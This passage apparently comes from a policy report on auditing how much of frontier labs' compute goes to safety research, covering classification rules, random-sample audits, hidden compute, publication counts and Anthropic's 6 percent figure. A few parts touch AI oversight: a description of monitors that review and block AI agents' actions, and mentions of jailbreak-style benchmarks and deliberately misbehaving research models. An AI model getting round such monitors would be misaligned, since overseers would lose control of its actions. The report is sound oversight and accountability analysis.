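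The AI Futures Project doesn't apply "any" consistently, though. It defines other R&D as work with "minimal" capabilities effects, and it says the exact definition matters little as long as a lab can't use supposedly harmless compute for large capability gains. The difference could decide how rlopez's project is classified. A report on how a model cheats would probably help product engineers a little, so the project would fail a test of "any" effect but pass a test of "minimal" effect. An auditor would need the lab to choose one word before the count begins.

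Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* why a strict rule suits a slowdown. They want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify an activity even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities. They also think missing work that speeds up AI progress is much worse than including work that doesn't. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything a lab does as capabilities, even though no lab could get round it by redescribing its work. They want labs to be able to use the remaining compute for safety, and they want outsiders to keep access to models because access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

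A strict rule also means the auditor doesn't have to do the weighing that a balance test requires. In the verifier's case, the auditor could decide from the agent's higher programming score alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, predicts that most research will mix safety and capabilities and that regulators will struggle to separate them, partly because the companies know more about the work.

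The rule is much less suited to measuring how much safety research a lab does. A lab that did a lot of useful safety research with side benefits for its products would report the same safety share as a lab that did none. Even if only one-fifth of the safety work spilled over into capabilities, as in Gan's model, the strict rule would count every hour of it as capabilities.

The rule could also change what a lab studies. Under a cap, safety research that improves the product would compete with ordinary capabilities research for limited compute. A lab might then favour safety research with no use in the product, which would not compete for that compute, even though a safety method does most good when a lab builds it into the models people use.

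A lab can also do work that has little effect on capabilities and nothing to do with safety. Westover and Sheffield's categories outside capabilities include "narrow product development" as well as "narrow safety activities". If a lab's other R&D uses 4 percent of its compute and half of that is product development, only 2 percent of its compute goes to safety research. Reporting three amounts would be better for a safety label: safety research with minimal capability effects, research that serves both aims, and product development that serves neither. Readers could then use the first figure alone if they prefer the strict rule, or add some or all of the second if they think it too harsh.

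The AI Futures Project's August proposal avoids the need to classify research in another way. It would require labs to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and to publish the results and code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. A lab could still do capabilities research with that compute, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the lab had published the work.

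The drawback is that a lab might keep its best code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less informative about its real models. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5 percent of compute, which it considers low enough to tolerate even if labs effectively used all of it for capabilities, and raise the share to perhaps 25 percent if the scheme worked.

### One allocation, several safety shares

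Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure assigns 64 percent of the lab's compute to capabilities R&D, 19 percent to customers, 4 percent to safeguard classifiers and 4 percent to other R&D, with 7 percent idle. The remaining 2 percent is customer use that feeds into training. They describe it as part of customer use, but the shares add up to 100 percent only if it is separate from the 19 percent. They count it as capabilities compute, which brings the capabilities total to 66 percent. The 2-point ambiguity is small relative to that total, but it is half the size of the 4 percent that might be safety research.

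They also show the same lab after it moves compute away from capabilities. Capabilities R&D falls to 19 percent, other R&D and classifiers rise to 11 percent each, and customers get 51 percent. The table gives the safety share for both versions, on the generous assumption that all the other R&D is safety research.

| What counts as safety | Base | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other R&D | All compute | 4% | 11% |
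| Other R&D | All compute except idle | 4 of 93 = 4.3% | 11 of 93 = 11.8% |
| Other R&D | R&D compute | 4 of 68 = 5.9% | 11 of 30 = 36.7% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | All compute | 8% | 22% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | R&D compute and classifiers | 8 of 72 = 11.1% | 22 of 41 = 53.7% |

The choice of base matters much more in the second version. The lab could accurately report that 11 percent of its compute goes to safety, or that more than half of its research and safeguards compute does.

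Safety's share of R&D compute can also rise without any new safety research. Suppose the lab cuts capabilities R&D from 64 to 32 percent of total compute, uses the freed chips to serve customers, and keeps safety research at 4 percent. Safety's share of R&D compute rises from 5.9 to 11.1 percent. The lab's mix of research has really changed, and someone worried about the speed of AI progress should welcome that, but it would be wrong to report that the lab had nearly doubled its safety effort. Safety's share of total compute has the opposite fault, since it falls when the lab rents more chips to serve customers, even if the amount of safety research stays the same.

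A lab can prevent most of this confusion by publishing the GPU-hours along with the percentages and using the same base in every report. The same applies to the allocation Anthropic published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The other large choice in the table is how to count classifiers. Dean and Larsen's definition leaves some doubt about whether to include monitors that watch a lab's own AI agents. Constantin reported an overhead of about 20 percent for OpenAI's new monitoring, and at that level monitoring could become the largest item in any safety total that included it. Running a monitor protects people but produces no research, so a lab that calls its figure "safety research" should count the compute used to develop the monitor but not the compute used to run it.

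### Thirty projects drawn at random

Tracing an entry as far as rlopez's report takes skilled work, and nobody could do it by hand for every job at a large lab. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities total. The lab or its auditor would choose them at random, weighted by the compute each project used, so a project with 400,000 GPU-hours is ten times as likely to come up on each draw as one with 40,000. This weighting suits the claim, which is about compute. If every project had the same chance, 30 draws from a lab with 200 tiny safety projects and one huge mislabelled one would miss the huge project about 85 percent of the time.

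Suppose the auditor examines 30 projects and finds that the lab labelled all of them correctly. Some of the compute could still be mislabelled, and the auditor can calculate how much. Call the mislabelled share of the compute *p*. The chance that one draw misses it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 30 independent draws all miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 30 times. To find the largest share that could escape notice 5 percent of the time, set that chance to 0.05:

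(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The auditor can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 9.5 percent of this compute was mislabelled. In the illustrative disclosure, other R&D is 4 percent of all compute, so the error is at most 0.38 percentage points and the true share could be as low as about 3.6 percent. An error of that size would hardly affect an estimate of how fast the lab is advancing, and it wouldn't make the safety label much less reliable.

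If one of the 30 projects is mislabelled, the upper limit rises from 9.5 percent to about 15. Getting the limit below 5 percent takes 59 draws, all of them clean, and getting it below 1 percent takes 299. But with a new sample of 30 every two weeks, a lab would have 780 draws in a year, and if every one were clean, the limit on the average mislabelled share for the year would be about 0.4 percent. Many of those draws would land on the same large projects, which saves effort, although the auditor would still have to check what each project did in the latest period.

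The calculation assumes that the examiner recognises every mislabelled project that comes up. If the examiner notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 19 percent. Mislabelling is hard to spot from public descriptions, because a paragraph about rlopez's project could be accurate and still leave out the training run that later used its data. An auditor who can read the code and search the log is much more likely to find that run, so the published descriptions are best used to let outside experts question the lab's definition of safety research.

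The lab has to fix its list of projects and labels before anyone draws the sample, and someone other than the lab should draw it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a method that would help. The company gives the verifier a signed fingerprint of its records but keeps the records themselves. Later the verifier picks some at random, and the company has to enter them into a secure environment for examination. A record altered in the meantime won't match its fingerprint. The verifier can therefore rely on records made at the time without holding the company's business secrets or its customers' data.

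The sample comes only from work outside the capabilities total, so it can't catch safety research that a lab has wrongly counted as capabilities. That error makes the lab look worse, so Dean and Larsen have no reason to worry about it. An auditor who wants an accurate safety share, not just an upper limit, would draw a second sample from the 64 percent counted as capabilities.

### Compute missing from the log

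A job that isn't in the log can't be sampled, so finding 30 clean projects, or even 3,000, provides no evidence about it. Lifland therefore treats the search for hidden compute as a separate task. Compute can be missing from the log without any dishonesty. A lab may have just bought a company with its own cluster, or a research group may have opened a cloud account on a manager's credit card.

To find it, an auditor starts from the lab's total capacity. In any period, the number of chips multiplied by the hours should equal the logged hours plus the idle hours. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A lab of that size has about 585 million GPU-hours in two weeks. With Dean and Larsen's illustrative shares, about 41 million of these would be idle and 23 million would go to other R&D.

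Idle time, as Dean and Larsen count it, includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. The lab should estimate it from maintenance records, installation dates and readings of which chips were in use, not by subtracting the logged hours from capacity. If it used subtraction, the figures would always balance and any unlogged job would be counted as idle time.

Records of chip purchases are the most direct evidence of capacity for a lab that owns its chips. They are less useful for OpenAI and Anthropic because, as Epoch AI notes, cloud partners own virtually all the chips those labs use. Google and Meta own most of their chips but use many of them for advertising and recommendations, and Google also uses some to serve cloud customers. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half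 of Google's AI compute. An auditor at DeepMind would need Google's internal allocation records as well as its purchase orders.

Cloud invoices are better for a lab that rents its chips. Suppose the invoices for a quarter show 50 million chip-hours, the log accounts for 46 million, and another 1 million were idle. The auditor can ask about the missing 3 million, and the provider can say which data centre they were in. However, the auditor has to know about every provider, and can check the lab's payment records for any it left out.

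The public can't do this check. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's filing to sell shares does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that by early November the company had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from them.

Anthropic's IPO filing gives a total compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If Anthropic published a log-based disclosure for the same months showing that customers used 60 percent of the GPU-hours, an outsider would have good reason to ask why. Prices differ between chips and contracts, so the shares of spending and GPU-hours needn't match exactly, but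 a gap that large would be hard to explain by price alone.

A working chip draws far more electricity than an idle one, so an auditor can check the compute log against a power meter. If the log lists a hall of chips as idle while the meter shows it near full power, something was running. The meter can't show whose job it was or whether it was safety research. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies whether the current a single chip draws can reveal that its work differed from what its operator declared. That might one day help an auditor confirm that a job logged as a small evaluation wasn't a training run. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that technical tools of this sort aren't ready to deploy.

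Outsiders can also estimate a lab's total compute, and Epoch AI does this for OpenAI in two ways. The first is to calculate how many chips OpenAI's projected 1.9 gigawatts could power at the end of 2025, which depends heavily on the mix of chips. An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment needs about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt can power about 690 H100s. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s does the work of about 1,210 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips follow the mix Nvidia was selling each year. The second method divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by the price of a GPU-hour.

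| OpenAI's compute, in H100 equivalents | From power (90% range) | From cloud spending (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

The two methods' estimates differ by about 6 percent for 2025 and by about a third for 2024. The close match for 2025 is encouraging, but OpenAI itself supplied the power figure, so a lab that misstated its capacity could distort this check too.

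Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate. The main evidence is a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

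There is also a dispute about whether a lab's total should include the compute that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic may not control these chips. Epoch AI counts this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which doesn't. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to roughly 25 percent. An increase of 25 percent would lower a safety share of 4 percent to 3.2 percent, with no change in the research.

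A rough outside estimate of a lab's total compute can therefore be good enough to check the share it reports using for safety research. If a lab logged 1.74 million H100 equivalents but really had 2.19 million, the top of Epoch AI's range, and all the missing compute went to other uses, a reported 4 percent would really be 3.2 percent. A lab could report 8 percent when the true share was 4 only by leaving half its compute out of the logs, and Epoch AI's estimates would probably reveal a gap that large. Checking a cap on capabilities research requires a much more accurate estimate. A lab allowed to use 20 percent of its compute for capabilities research could double that research with unlogged chips equal to only a fifth of its recorded total, an amount that could easily fall within the error of an outside estimate.

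An auditor can't rule out that a lab is renting chips elsewhere just by counting the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves many chips that a lab could rent.

### The estimate of 6 percent error

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a lab under a cap would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. That figure comes from their analysis of how a disclosure could go wrong and what would counter each problem, not from a trial audit. They say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

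The extra auditing would depend heavily on how much access auditors have. The AI Futures Project's August proposal lists several levels. At the lowest, auditors see only public information. At the next, the company also answers a set of questions. Above that, auditors get the same access as an employee, and then they work inside the company. At the highest level, they check compute directly, for example with devices that record traffic between machines. The group thinks that auditors inside the company, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for rules within one country.

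Dean and Larsen want labs to put the disclosures in the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53, and later in financial reports or another channel with real liability. They accept that executives could still lie, or that staff could mislead them. But they expect a chief executive and board who could be punished for a false figure to order a good deal of their own checking. Each disclosure would also list the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and give an estimated error rate, so readers could judge whether 6 percent was realistic.

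How much a 6 percent error matters for a safety label depends on where it falls. If the error is all capabilities compute missing from the log, a lab that reports devoting 4 percent of its compute to safety research actually devotes about 3.8 percent. If the error is 6 percent of the hours within each category, the true figure is between about 3.8 and 4.2 percent. But if 6 percent of the lab's total compute could be in the wrong category, the error is larger than the lab's entire safety research share, and the auditor could distinguish a lab that devotes 4 percent from one that devotes 20 percent, but not from one that devotes 8 percent.

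## Publication records: what papers show about a lab's safety work

An outsider needs a lab's permission to see its charters or compute logs, but anyone can read its published papers. Several researchers have therefore counted publications to estimate how much safety research labs do. These counts are good evidence of which safety topics a lab has worked on, but not of how many resources it put into them, because labs publish some kinds of work more readily than others and one paper may take a few GPU-hours while another takes millions.

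### Counting a lab's safety papers

Counting a lab's safety papers involves gathering its papers, deciding which to include, sorting them by topic and checking whether another reader would sort them the same way. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) did this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that covers January 2022 to July 2024.

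They searched the companies' websites by hand and ran a program over a large public archive of preprints to find papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They included the papers that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They judged this from the title and abstract, and read further when unsure.

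Each of these rules can leave out real safety work. For example, the study lists no papers on multi-agent safety, which concerns risks from interactions between AI systems. Yet DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues explain that DeepMind's papers on such subjects had a first author from elsewhere, weren't linked on its website, or had titles like "Melting Pot 2.0" that contained none of the search terms.

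Researchers increasingly use language models to sort papers, so they need to know how far two classifiers agree. Simple percentages can mislead here. Suppose two classifiers read the same 1,000 papers, each labels 50 as safety research, and 30 papers are on both lists. They also agree that 930 papers are not safety research, so they agree on 96 percent of the total. But two classifiers that each chose 50 papers at random would agree about 90.5 percent of the time, because both would leave out most papers. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

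kappa = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value makes sense because, of the 70 papers that at least one classifier chose, both chose only 30.

### The 2024 count of three labs

Delaney and colleagues ended up with 80 papers. They put each in the one category that fitted best, used a language model to check their choices, and changed some.

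| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 |
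| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The largest category is one of the most commercially useful. Delaney and colleagues note that training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots much more helpful. Under Dean and Larsen's strict rule, many of the 31 papers might not count as safety research.

An error in the study's code had excluded some relevant papers, and fixing it raised the total from 61 to 80. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a web page about the study, still gave the old figure. The corrected study also attributes 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic, although its total for that category is 19. The 17 may be left over from the earlier version.

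Even the corrected count probably missed many papers. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), the forum post that shared the study, Arthur Conmy estimated that the data omitted about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output. One of the study's authors replied that both searches had missed the papers Conmy listed, and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies inconsistently. Such omissions could greatly affect comparisons between labs. Anthropic published 12 of the 17 interpretability papers counted, or 71 percent. If the other five were all from Google DeepMind and another five were missing, Anthropic's share would be 55 percent.

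Conmy also pointed out that the study included Anthropic's short "Circuit Updates" but not Google DeepMind blog posts of a similar standard. Anthropic called its updates papers on its website, and the study followed each company's own labels. This rule is consistent, but a lab can raise its count by calling more of its posts papers.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers gathered many more papers and used language models for most of the sorting. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, defined broadly enough to include harms from products already in use. After credit for joint papers was divided, such work made up 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of the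 universities'.

These shares depend on the total used as the base, as shares of compute do. Before the adjustment, Strauss and colleagues list 383 safety papers from companies and 2,157 company papers under "all generative AI". If the 2,157 include the 383, safety's share is 18 percent, and the study's overall total of 9,439 papers counts every safety paper twice. If they don't, the row's name is misleading and the share is 383 of 2,540, or 15 percent.

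The choice of database can matter even more. OpenAlex, the open research database that Strauss and colleagues used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they added papers from the company's website. They did not do the same for Meta, so they probably undercounted its research.

The researchers also found that two models can classify the same paper differently. They asked OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 what share of papers on testing dealt substantively with AI systems in use. The estimates ranged from about 15 to 35 percent, and both models left many papers unclassified. When the researchers pressed Claude, it moved most of its unclassified papers into the pre-release group.

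Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, estimated the safety share of research output at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model classified 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles alone. The estimated share rose at OpenAI and fell steadily at Anthropic. But a commenter noticed that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which the study hadn't searched. The decline may therefore reflect where Anthropic posts its research more than how much safety research it does.

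Other counts cover the whole field and can give context for a lab's share. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences into four classes by title and abstract. Safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Silva treats the definitions as the study's main design decision. The safety class includes misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, while discrimination and loss of privacy fall under ethics. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, much of the ethics class would also count as safety research.

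*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) instead starts with hand-made lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. After a language model removed irrelevant papers, each remaining paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of keywords from both lists. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. Only 9.5 percent of papers were mixed. Because the score depends on vocabulary, a lab could change it by rewriting an abstract.

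| Count | Papers gathered | Basis for sorting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Three labs, 2022 to July 2024 | People read titles and abstracts; a model checked | 80 safety papers |
| Strauss and colleagues | Five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | A model read titles and abstracts | 16% of company papers, 12% of university papers |
| *Mind the Gap!* | AI safety and ethics papers | Keywords, then a model | 44.6% safety, 45.9% ethics, 9.5% mixed |
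| Finke | Three labs' websites, up to 2025 | A model read titles | Safety share rising at OpenAI, falling at Anthropic |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Models read titles and abstracts | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |

A lab that said 6 percent of its papers were about safety would look average compared with Silva's figure for 2025, but low compared with the 16 percent that Strauss and colleagues found at companies. The two figures differ partly because the studies gathered different papers and partly because they defined safety differently.

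An auditor can also gather safety papers by looking at who wrote them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends an existing collection with safety-related papers from 35 labs, including Anthropic, Google Research and Meta, and from selected individuals. A list like this helps find papers that a keyword search would miss, but there is a risk that a famous name can make a borderline paper look like safety research. Ren and colleagues call this "safety by association" and argue that some papers pass as safety research mainly because a safety team wrote them.

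### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

All these counts sort papers by topic, and *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, is the main reason to doubt that a paper's topic shows what it achieved. Ren and colleagues used 12 ordinary ability tests to compute a capabilities score for 26 chat models, and the score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then compared this score with safety benchmarks and treated correlations below 40 percent as low.

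About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability or to the compute used in training. Benchmarks on the same topic often gave opposite results.

| Topic | Closely tied to ability | Not closely tied |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | ETHICS, on recognising everyday moral norms: 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI, on harmful conduct in text adventure games: −49.9% |
| Bias | BBQ Disambiguated, on questions with a clear answer: 76.8% | CrowS-Pairs, on stereotypes: 28.5% |
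| Robustness | ANLI, on questions chosen to fool older models: 81.5% | TAP, on prompts written to get round a model's restrictions: −42.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score: 95.5% | Root-mean-square calibration error: 20.1% |

A negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. The calibration figures compare each measure with accuracy on a general knowledge test. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a better-informed model gets a better score even if it is no better at judging its own uncertainty.

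An auditor can't infer that work improved safety separately from ability just because the paper is about machine ethics. Labs also don't always choose benchmarks carefully. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind reported BBQ Disambiguated as a safety measure, although the benchmark's designers had included it only for comparison with ambiguous questions.

Ren and colleagues' method has an important limit for judging a single paper. Its correlations compare different models, while a typical safety paper tests a method on one model. If researchers train the same model with and without their safety method, and its ETHICS score rises while its ability scores stay the same, extra ability can't explain the gain. An auditor can check whether a paper includes this comparison. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could agree to hold the model constant, but they say such norms have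 been weak in the past.

The models in the study are also old, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking the correlations again as training methods change. But the problem probably also affects much of the later literature, since Silva found that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which safety gains reduced accuracy, and a method with that effect is less likely to be capabilities research under another name.

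### OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper

In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which tests how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The team had a weak model label a set of tasks, making some mistakes, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. The strong model could copy the mistakes or do better than the weak model. In one set of experiments, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

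The paper is strong evidence that OpenAI did some research on the problem named in its pledge and had a result within six months. Other researchers also took up the question. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model can outperform its weak teacher by at least the amount the two disagree, and finds that the weak teacher's quality is one of the main limits on the approach.

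Whether *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* counts as safety research depends on the method of classification. Its subtitle is *Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision*, so a model that read only titles could file it under capabilities. Delaney and colleagues discuss it under human feedback. Its stated purpose fits a definition of safety research based on intent, but its measure of success is how well the strong model performs ordinary tasks. If OpenAI later used the method to train a product, that product could be more capable. Ren and colleagues make a similar criticism of scalable oversight, the wider field of supervising models that people can't easily check. They found that two datasets common in that field had correlations of 77.7 and 88.8 percent with general ability.

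The paper provides very little evidence about whether the team received its promised compute. A team could have written it with either 1 percent or 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, and some of the work may have begun before the pledge. The compute shortage that Kahn's sources described may also have prevented some experiments, which would not appear in the publication record.

### A lower bound on safety compute

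Papers can sometimes show that a lab used at least a certain amount of compute on safety research. If a paper gives a model's size and the amount of text used to train it, an outsider can estimate the calculations with the rule that Ren and colleagues used for many of their models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a safety paper describes 60 training runs, each training a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 1 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Each run takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

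At an H100's maximum speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, one run takes about 167 GPU-hours and all 60 take about 10,000. Real training is slower, so 10,000 is a careful lower bound. At 40 percent of maximum speed, the total would be 25,000 GPU-hours.

That is tiny compared with a large lab's compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the start of 2024. One percent of that is 1,000 chips, or about 8.8 million GPU-hours over a year. It would take almost 900 papers like this one to use that much.

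The bound is loose because a paper usually describes only the experiments that worked. Failed runs, pilot studies, debugging and projects that never lead to a paper also use compute. At OpenAI and MiniMax, final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of R&D spending. If safety projects follow the same pattern, they use four to ten times as much compute as their published runs required. Labs also tend to keep the size of their largest models secret, so an outsider has to leave out the runs that probably used the most compute.

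The figure can also be too high to serve as a lower bound. An outsider who adds the cost of training GPT-4 to a paper that only used the model counts product development as safety research. Two papers may report the same runs, and a university partner may have supplied some of the chips.

Even a well-made lower bound can show only that a lab used at least a certain amount of compute for safety research. If published safety papers had clearly required 5 percent of OpenAI's compute, the report that the Superalignment team got 1 to 2 percent would look doubtful, provided the team had done that work. But a bound of 0.01 percent can't show that a lab failed to provide 20 percent, because the rest may have gone to unpublished work. To check whether it did, an auditor would need the compute log, with each paper matched to its project code.

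### What labs publish and what they withhold

Publication counts can greatly overstate safety's share of a lab's research if the lab keeps most of its capabilities work secret. A commenter on Finke's count argued that, for this reason, safety's share can't be determined from public data. Suppose a lab finishes 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects in a year, and publishes half of the safety projects and 5 percent of the capabilities projects. It would have 10 safety papers and 9 capabilities papers, so safety would make up 53 percent of its papers but only 10 percent of its projects. If the lab stopped publishing capabilities research, safety's share of its papers would rise to 100 percent.

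The same commenter noted that Google DeepMind does far more scientific research outside its chatbot business than the other two labs. It can publish that research without helping competitors build better chatbots, and these extra papers make safety's share of its publications look smaller.

Labs also withhold safety work. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, because a paper on defending a model can help people attack it. Labs may also withhold safety methods that would improve a competitor's products. Research on models deliberately made to misbehave could create legal trouble, since a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company knew how its product could fail. That might help explain why the study found only one paper on the subject.

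Very few published papers cover the safeguards in AI products. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although AI companies use both in their products. A lab with a large and effective safeguards team could therefore look inactive in a publication count.

Changes in publication counts over time are hard to interpret too. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that AI publications fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and especially steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be holding back papers for competitive reasons and that its shift towards products probably contributed. A lab that starts delaying papers by a year will seem to do less safety research during that year, even if it does as much as before.

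Some labs publish more to improve their reputation. Delaney and colleagues expect interpretability papers to help with hiring, because technical researchers can recognise impressive work even if most customers never notice it. A lab that publishes for this reason may still be doing valuable research, but an auditor who counts papers will overestimate its effort compared with that of a lab that doesn't write papers.

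Joint papers raise the separate problem of how much credit each lab should get. Strauss and colleagues divide the credit by authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Under Delaney and colleagues' rule for preprints, the same paper counts fully or not at all, depending on who is listed first. Suppose a lab has three of a paper's 30 authors but supplied all the compute. Dividing the credit by authors gives it a tenth of a paper, which is a reasonable measure of its part in the writing but greatly understates its share of the compute.

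Counting papers also ignores their quality. Stein-Perlman planned to have safety researchers score each paper in his follow-up collection, *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024*, but gave up largely because he expected to have trouble finding scorers. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index does use expert judgment, but technical safety research is only one of four indicators in its "existential safety" section, where Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+. The seven reviewers grade that section as a whole and choose their own weights, so the grade doesn't measure a lab's research alone.

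An auditor with access to the lab can correct for some of these biases by asking for a list of all finished projects, including unpublished ones, with the date of each result and the reason for any delay. The auditor can then compare publication rates for safety and capabilities research. In the example above, the list would include 200 projects, compared with 19 published papers, and the share of safety work would fall from 53 percent to 10 percent.

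## Anthropic's 6 percent figure and the outsiders who could check such claims

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its compute goes to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* puts it at about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20. An auditor would need access to Anthropic's internal records to check the figure. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had unusually good access for eleven weeks from August to October but did not verify how the company divides its compute.

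### What the 6 percent measures

Anthropic released the figure a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's argument that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can check the total against cloud invoices and power readings, but the safety share is harder to verify because it also depends on how somebody sorts the jobs.

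The 6 percent is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. According to Downing's account of Anthropic's securities filing, serving customers made up less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. If R&D made up two-thirds, 6 percent of R&D would be 4 percent of the total, or about $14 million of safety compute a week. Both numbers are approximate because the filing covers spending rather than GPU-hours, and its half-year ended about two weeks before the measured week began.

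"Safety work" can also be broader than safety research. Anthropic runs monitors on its AI agents. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements, describes two of them. One checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The other reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers.

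These monitors produce no research, so if they accounted for a third of the 6 percent, safety research would have taken only 4 percent of R&D compute. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests raises a similar question, because a lab often does it while training the product. An auditor would want the definition Anthropic's staff used to sort the jobs and a list of the projects they counted, largest first.

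Anthropic cautioned that the share doesn't directly measure its safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. This is plausible, since a researcher can learn a lot about a finished model's behaviour with a few chips. But a lab could use the same argument to excuse any low figure, so a lab that relies on it should also publish the share of research staff time that goes to safety. The explanation would be convincing if safety took 6 percent of a lab's R&D compute and 20 percent of its researchers' hours, but not if it took 6 percent of both.

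Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven R&D used about 12 percent of its R&D compute in the same period. Adding this to the 6 percent could count some compute twice, because an experiment that Claude runs for a safety team might belong in both categories.

### What one week can show

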